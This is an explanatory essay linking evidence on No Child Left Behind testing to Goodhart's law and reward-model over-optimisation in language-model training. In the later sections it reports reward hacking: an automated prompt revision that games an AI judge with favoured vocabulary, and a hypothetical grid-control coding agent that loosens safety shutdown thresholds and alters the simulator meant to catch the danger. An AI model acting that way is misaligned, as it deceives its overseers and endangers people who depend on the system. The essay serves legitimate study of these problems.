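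The weak results in reading have no settled explanation. Hoxby suggested that children learn mathematics almost entirely at school, while parents have much more influence on reading. The sociologist Christopher Jencks objected that family background should then matter more for reading than for mathematics scores, and that Jacob and Dee's results did not fit this. Ladd wondered whether the tests were responsible. Pupils had made gains on the states' reading tests that did not appear on NAEP, and reading lessons may match NAEP's content less closely than mathematics lessons do. If so, NAEP missed some real progress in reading, although coaching for the state tests would produce the same gap.

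### Time taken from other subjects

Schools moved teaching time from science and social studies to mathematics and English, without adding to the total for the main academic subjects. Dee and colleagues used national surveys that asked teachers, before and after the law, how many hours they spent on each subject, which is more reliable than asking them to remember what had changed. By 2008, NCLB had raised the share of teaching time in these subjects that went to mathematics and English from about 74 percent by 3.6 percentage points, or around 45 minutes a week.

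Most of the extra teaching time went to English, where scores barely moved. Mathematics scores rose, but the increase in time spent on mathematics was too small to be statistically significant, so extra hours are unlikely to explain most of the gain. Better use of the existing hours, or better teachers, would fit the figures more easily.

Researchers have not found that science scores fell, and one study of schools close to missing their targets found gains of up to 0.07 SD in science. Jacob suggests that better reading and mathematics may have helped pupils in other subjects. The losses in art, music and physical education are harder to measure. In a federal survey, 90 percent of elementary teachers reported no change in time for the arts between 2004–05 and 2006–07, but reports of cuts were more common in schools identified under NCLB as needing improvement.

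### Koretz and Goldhaber on the balance

Koretz accepts that accountability caused part of the rise in younger pupils' mathematics scores. He calls this the approach's most substantial benefit but judges that the harm greatly outweighs it. The harms he lists include score inflation, cheating, bad test preparation and training new teachers to regard such preparation as good teaching, although he admits the evidence for the last is the thinnest.

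He also gives three reasons to discount the mathematics gain. The first is that it seems to disappear by the end of high school. Goldhaber reports very little change in twelfth-grade NAEP scores. But NAEP has no state-level results for high-school mathematics after 2000, so researchers cannot repeat Dee and Jacob's comparison for high school. Evidence from individual states is more encouraging. Elementary pupils in Florida whose schools had received a failing grade before NCLB kept their mathematics gains into middle school, and some of the Texas pupils were still better off at 25.

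Koretz's second reason is that scores rose much less on two other tests, the long-term NAEP and the international mathematics and science test TIMSS. The TIMSS results support him. By 2007, American fourth-graders had gained 11 points in mathematics, compared with 4 in the other wealthy countries that took part, and Jacob and Dee put the difference at only 8 percent of a standard deviation. On the long-term NAEP, though, Manyee Wong and colleagues found that public schools gained significantly relative to Catholic schools. Koretz's third reason is that teachers took time from other subjects for mathematics, but the surveys of teaching hours provide little support for this.

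Goldhaber thinks Koretz's account is one-sided. He points to Washington, D.C., where teachers faced unusually high stakes and scores rose on both NAEP and the district's own tests. The district also used observation and judgement to evaluate teachers, so Goldhaber takes it as evidence that a well-designed system can work. Koretz answers that some teachers can cheat while others in the same district teach well, and that one successful district does not change the overall national result.

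Both accept Dee and Jacob's study but disagree about how much inflated scores and bad teaching habits should count against a moderate gain in one subject, a disagreement that test scores cannot resolve.

### Whether more pressure kept working

NAEP mathematics scores stopped climbing well before Congress replaced the law. Fourth-graders' scores rose until the mid-2000s, then began to level off, and fell in 2015. In *The Accountability Plateau*, published by Education Next, Mark Schneider argued that accountability had greatly improved mathematics scores but that further gains would probably be smaller, if there were any. Brookings' *2018 Brown Center Report on American Education* finds the sharp rise and later flattening consistent with this view, but notes that many other things affect NAEP scores.

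Vivian Wong, Coady Wing and colleagues (2018), in *The Impact of Intensifying State Accountability Pressures on Student Achievement*, tested whether stricter rules raised scores further. Strictness varied widely between states. In 2007, a fourth-grader with a reading score of 170 on the NAEP scale would have counted as proficient in Mississippi, where the pass mark was equivalent to 163, but not in Indiana, where it was equivalent to 199. To measure strictness, the researchers took one fixed sample of schools and calculated how many would have failed under each state's rules in each year from 2003 to 2011. Any difference in this failure rate came from the rules, whereas actual failure rates are also higher in states with weaker pupils.

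A 2018 study found that stricter rules led to small gains in eighth-grade mathematics, mostly among the weakest pupils, and to none in fourth grade in either subject. The earlier *Are More Stringent NCLB State Accountability Systems Associated with Better Student Outcomes?* had inconsistent results on the same question. Manyee Wong and colleagues had found larger mathematics gains in both grades where pass marks were harder, so the fourth-grade evidence conflicts. Chalkbeat, in *Pressuring schools to raise test scores got diminishing returns*, contrasts the 2018 findings with the 8 points that fourth-graders gained in states that had no sanctions before NCLB. On this view, tightening accountability adds little to the gain from introducing it.

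The current dispute is over what happened when the pressure on schools eased. The Education Scorecard, a 2026 report on the test results of about 35 million pupils, dates the start of a long decline in scores to 2013, years before the pandemic. It lists social media, absenteeism and waivers from the law's requirements among the causes. After the Obama administration began to issue the waivers in 2011, states identified far fewer schools for improvement, which Thomas Kane, who co-wrote the report, compared to "turning off the smoke alarm". Jacob and Dee had warned in 2010 that the gains could be at risk if states separated test results from real consequences.

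Kane told Schwartz that accountability had played a part "on the way up" but that its role in the decline is "harder to determine". The timing only partly fits his argument, since mathematics scores had begun to level off while the targets were still rising. The plateau theory does not settle the question either. If tightening the rules added little, loosening them slightly should have done little harm, but the waivers and the 2015 law went further and freed most schools from any serious threat.

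A comparison like Dee and Jacob's would need a group of states that kept the old pressure, but by 2012 almost every state had a waiver. Jacob cites evaluations in several states that found no effect on pupils' performance or achievement gaps from the reforms that the waivers required in the weakest schools. However, those schools remained under pressure, and Kane's argument is mainly about the many that no longer were.

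## What the result means for Goodhart's law and for AI trained on proxies

### An argument against the strong reading

Dee and Jacob's result supplies the main premise of a short argument against the strong reading:

1. NCLB rewarded and punished schools according to a proxy, the state test score.
2. Schools gamed the proxy.
3. The law nevertheless improved the goal, pupils' command of mathematics.
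4. So rewarding a proxy can improve the goal even when people game it, and the strong reading is false as a universal claim.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises, so the argument depends on the third. A gain of 3.0 points refutes a universal claim just as well as a gain of 7.2 does, and even Koretz accepts that accountability caused part of the rise.

AIER, an American free-market institute, published an article that takes the strong reading, claiming that Goodhart's law predicts "the quality of actual learning suffers" when test scores become the main focus of education. That prediction failed for fourth-grade mathematics under NCLB. The education historian Diane Ravitch wrote in a 2018 blog post, *New Study Finds That NCLB Got Small and Diminishing Returns*, that anyone familiar with Campbell's law could have predicted such modest gains. But Campbell predicted corruption and distortion,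 whereas Ravitch was describing a small improvement.

A defender of the strong reading of Goodhart's law can change the claim in two ways. They can widen the goal from mathematics to education as a whole, so that lost art lessons and bad teaching habits count against the gain. This is close to Koretz's position, but it turns a law about proxies into a judgement that people have to make case by case. They can also claim that a proxy fails only under enough pressure. The NCLB results cannot refute that version, because they come from one fairly mild kind of pressure.

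Dee and Jacob's result does not weaken the moderate reading of Goodhart's law, because they did not compare NAEP gains with gains on the states' own tests and so did not measure how inflated the state scores had become. The cases from Chicago and New York, where high-stakes results improved and low-stakes results mostly did not, still support that reading.

Much of the evidence for gaming comes from different places and years than the evidence for the gain, which weakens the argument. Perhaps some schools taught and others cheated. In Atlanta, both happened in the same district. In 2015, a court convicted eleven Atlanta educators over a conspiracy to alter pupils' state test scores. A week later, Chad Aldeman wrote in *Campbell's Law, Cheating, and Atlanta's NAEP Score Gains*, for Education Next, that under Beverly Hall, the superintendent during the cheating, the city had also tied for the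 largest NAEP gains in eighth-grade reading and far outperformed other places in eighth-grade mathematics. Aldeman condemned the cheating but rejected the extreme form of Campbell's law, under which officials should not use data for any policy decision.

Atlanta is good evidence that gaming and improvement can happen together. Aldeman's comparison with other cities gives little reason to think the pressure caused the improvement, because it neither rules out other changes in Atlanta nor subtracts the city's earlier trend, a step Dee and Jacob took for states. The case also supports the moderate reading, since parents who relied on the state scores got false information about their children.

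### Measure, goal and error

The mathematics of Goodhart's law allows for both lasting gains and collapse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the measure as the goal plus an error, M = G + ξ. For an answer to a question, M is its score, G is its true quality, and ξ is whatever moves the score without moving the quality. Someone who picks answers with a high M gets a mixture of high quality and large errors, which depends on the tails of the distributions of G and ξ, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Human height has a light tail because nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has a heavy tail because a few people have thousands of times the average.

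Suppose first that quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, which have light tails, with variances of 4 and 1. On average, 4/(4 + 1), or 80 percent, of an answer's advantage in score is then real. An answer that scores 5 points above average is about 4 points better than average, and one that scores 10 points above is about 8 points better. Harder selection always improves quality, although the score overstates the second answer's advantage by about 2 points, compared with 1 for the first. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form. Quality keeps rising while the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers shrinks towards zero, so the moderate reading of the law holds but the strong one does not.

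Heavy-tailed errors behave differently. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, 100 at each quality level from 1 to 10. The scorer rates 990 of them correctly. It overrates the other ten, one at each level, by 20, 30, 40 and so on, up to 110 points, and the size of the error is unrelated to the answer's quality.

| Answers kept | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
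| Top-scoring 500 | 9.3 | 8.0 |
| Top-scoring 100 | 16.1 | 9.6 |
| Top-scoring 10 | 70.5 | 5.5 |

Selection works very well until overrated answers fill the shortlist, and then quality is no better than in a random draw. The scorer has the same faults in every row, and only the severity of selection changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this happens when quality has an upper limit and the errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. With exponential errors, whose tail is lighter than a power law's but heavier than a normal distribution's, quality rises and then stays flat. They also give a rough guide for selecting safely when errors may be heavy-tailed. Keeping less than the top 14 percent is risky even if score and quality have a correlation of 0.99, and safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

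The two papers define "weak" and "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law weak if expected quality stays below its maximum no matter how hard one selects, and strong if quality falls to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it weak if score and quality become uncorrelated among the top scorers, and strong if the correlation turns negative, as it does among the top 100 answers in the table. The example is therefore weak by Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definition and strong by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier one.

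Selecting the option that scores highest on a measure can do worse than picking at random only if the measure's error is related to the goal, for example if the error is most extreme for the worst options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how addicted users would become to what they had already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the system, measured satisfaction and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest measured satisfaction had a true score of 986, while the best version had 56,539.

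The goal improves at first on all the curves above for normal, exponential and power-law errors. The gain that Dee and Jacob found under NCLB's level of pressure therefore fits each of them, so we can't tell from it which one applies to schools.

### The true score in AI training

Developers of language models face the same problem because they cannot ask people to judge every answer. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict them, and use its score as the proxy. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

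The classic measurement of over-optimisation comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an OpenAI study using GPT-3 models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton could not afford enough human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these to serve as proxies. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

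For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original distribution. The constant α is the early rate of gain, and β determines how fast the damage grows. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula with data for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

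Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors the gold score would keep rising, as in the 80 percent example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were better in the training pairs, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance.

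The gold model stood in for human judgment, so the experiment leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues also thought their language models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and they warned against extrapolating their results to models that could.

### When each curve appears

Later work treats the rise and fall as one possibility among several. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under best-of-n sampling and some related methods the true score has at most one turning point, so it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple example of a faulty proxy that does no damage. If the scorer overrates every answer by the same amount, it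 still ranks them correctly, so the answer with the highest score is still the best one.

Wahi also reports a case of pure gaming in a working product. An automated process revised a prompt, with another AI system as the judge. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for explanation quality from 23.1 to 80.0 percent by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Under the strong reading, NCLB would have had the same result, with a large gain on the proxy and none on the goal.

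When accuracy does peak, it can do so early. In *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, fell under best-of-n sampling with no more than 48 answers per question, even as the reward kept rising. With a method that refined answers step by step, accuracy improved throughout the range tested. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and a more pessimistic way of scoring answers removed the fall. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on how developers search for high scores as well as on the proxy.

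It also depends on how much the proxy's makers know about the goal. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is now the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, more pressure brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Extra data helps slowly. Their experiments ran from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M by only about 40 percent. A large reward model again stood in for people, so the result awaits a test with human judgements.

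Some errors in a reward are harmless, and a few are useful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a model that often writes mediocre answers and seldom writes excellent ones. An accurate reward can draw it towards the mediocre answers, because they are common and still better than its average, and progress may then stall for a long time. A reward that wrongly marks those answers down prevents this, so the true score can rise faster than under a perfect reward. Errors usually do no harm when they affect answers that score below the model's starting average, or answers the model almost never writes. But in Shang and colleagues' proof, the longer training runs, the rarer the answers in this second group must be for the errors to remain harmless. The proofs also assume a much simpler model than a real language model.

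Research on more capable systems is less reassuring. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information about what people want a proxy can contain, some proxy pursued with limited pressure leaves people better off than they were without the AI system. But a highly capable system that pursues a fixed proxy without such a limit causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractical amount of information. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that is supposed to catch the danger. The result assumes that the system can't infer anything about the value of other outcomes from the value of one outcome, or of one cluster of similar outcomes.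 Real reward models generalise better than that, so the theorem probably overstates how much information a safe proxy needs.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit on optimisation because nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. Khalaf and colleagues can locate it for best-of-n sampling, but their method needs a sample of true scores. The two positions are compatible, since the method works when a developer can pay experts to check a few hundred answers but not when nobody can yet judge the system's effects.

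### How far schools resemble AI training

The school result gives some reason to expect that optimising an imperfect proxy can improve an AI system, but the strength of this inference depends on how similar the two cases are.

Schools under No Child Left Behind and language models trained on proxies both began with slack, meaning improvements that were available before anyone applied pressure. Districts could spend more on teaching and schools could make better use of their hours, and a threat gave them a reason to do so. An untuned language model has obvious faults that even a crude reward model can penalise. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model, which started with better answers, gained less from optimisation than a smaller one did, as one would expect if the first gains come from removing slack.

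The easiest way to raise the proxy may also be to advance the goal, as with the extra mathematics courses in the Texas high schools at risk of the bottom rating. *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, a forum post, applies this idea to test design. If an official test always contains 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, teachers will drill those two answers, but if it draws questions at random from the whole multiplication table, they have to teach the table. Commenters replied that music or conversation in Spanish is much harder to test this way, and that people disagree about what schools should teach. Rewards for AI also vary in how well they measure the goal. A program can check a sum more reliably than a reward model can judge whether advice was helpful. Even so, Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and that the tests used to reward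 code are incomplete.

AI training can also have a separate check, as NCLB did with NAEP. Wahi recommends keeping evidence of quality that is independent of the score being optimised. But that independence is easier to lose in AI development. The law keeps NAEP free of stakes, whereas a developer who consults a held-out test after every training run and keeps the version that scores best is optimising for that test too.

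The differences are at least as important. Schools had one round of state tests a year and could try only a limited number of things. Gao and colleagues selected the best of up to 60,000 answers to a single prompt. In the table above, moderate selection looks excellent but extreme selection is useless, and nobody could have predicted the collapse from the moderate results alone. Schools probably never came close to extreme selection.

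Teachers also care about what children learn, apart from any reward. Palladium's *Mesa-Optimization is Destroying Education* applies an idea from AI alignment to schools and treats the separate aims that develop inside an institution as a threat to its purpose. Under NCLB, some of those aims were a safeguard, since a teacher who wants pupils to understand fractions will resist replacing the lesson with drill. Criminal law is another safeguard, as the Atlanta convictions show. Training a language model against a reward model has neither safeguard unless developers build in something similar. They can penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, but Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original model.

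Dee and Jacob estimated an average effect over five years. An average is a reasonable way to judge a school policy, because a disaster in one district does not undo the gains in the others. It is much less useful for the electricity grid, where a single blackout could outweigh years of good service. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy distinguish merely disappointing results from catastrophic ones, which undo benefits people already had. Their two reference points are the value people would have had with no AI system and the usually far lower value of an outcome unrelated to human preferences. Dee and Jacob's comparison with a world without NCLB resembles the first, but their study has no equivalent of the second, so it cannot show how likely an AI system is to cause catastrophic harm.

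### Whether the plateau in schools was a peak

NAEP mathematics scores rose, levelled off and then fell over time. Gao and colleagues found a curve of similar shape, but they plotted scores against optimisation, and pressure on schools did not rise steadily over time because it eased when the waivers began. If Kane is right that the loss of pressure contributed to the later decline, schools are the reverse of the AI case, in which the true score falls because pressure increases. The size of the change in pressure is also disputed. A commentary carried by NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, argues that the 2015 law kept test-based accountability but moved responsibility for sanctions to the states.

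Levelling off is not a sign of a coming fall. Aouad and colleagues propose a formula in which each further unit of pressure brings a smaller gain even while the true score is still rising. Schools may have used up the easy improvements. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential case, where the goal stops improving but more pressure does no harm, would also produce a plateau.

To identify a peak like the one seen in AI training, researchers would need to find that tighter rules raised state scores and lowered NAEP scores. The 2018 study by Vivian Wong, Coady Wing and colleagues comes closest to testing this. It found small or no gains under stricter rules, which fits diminishing returns better than over-optimisation, at least for the range of pressure that states applied.
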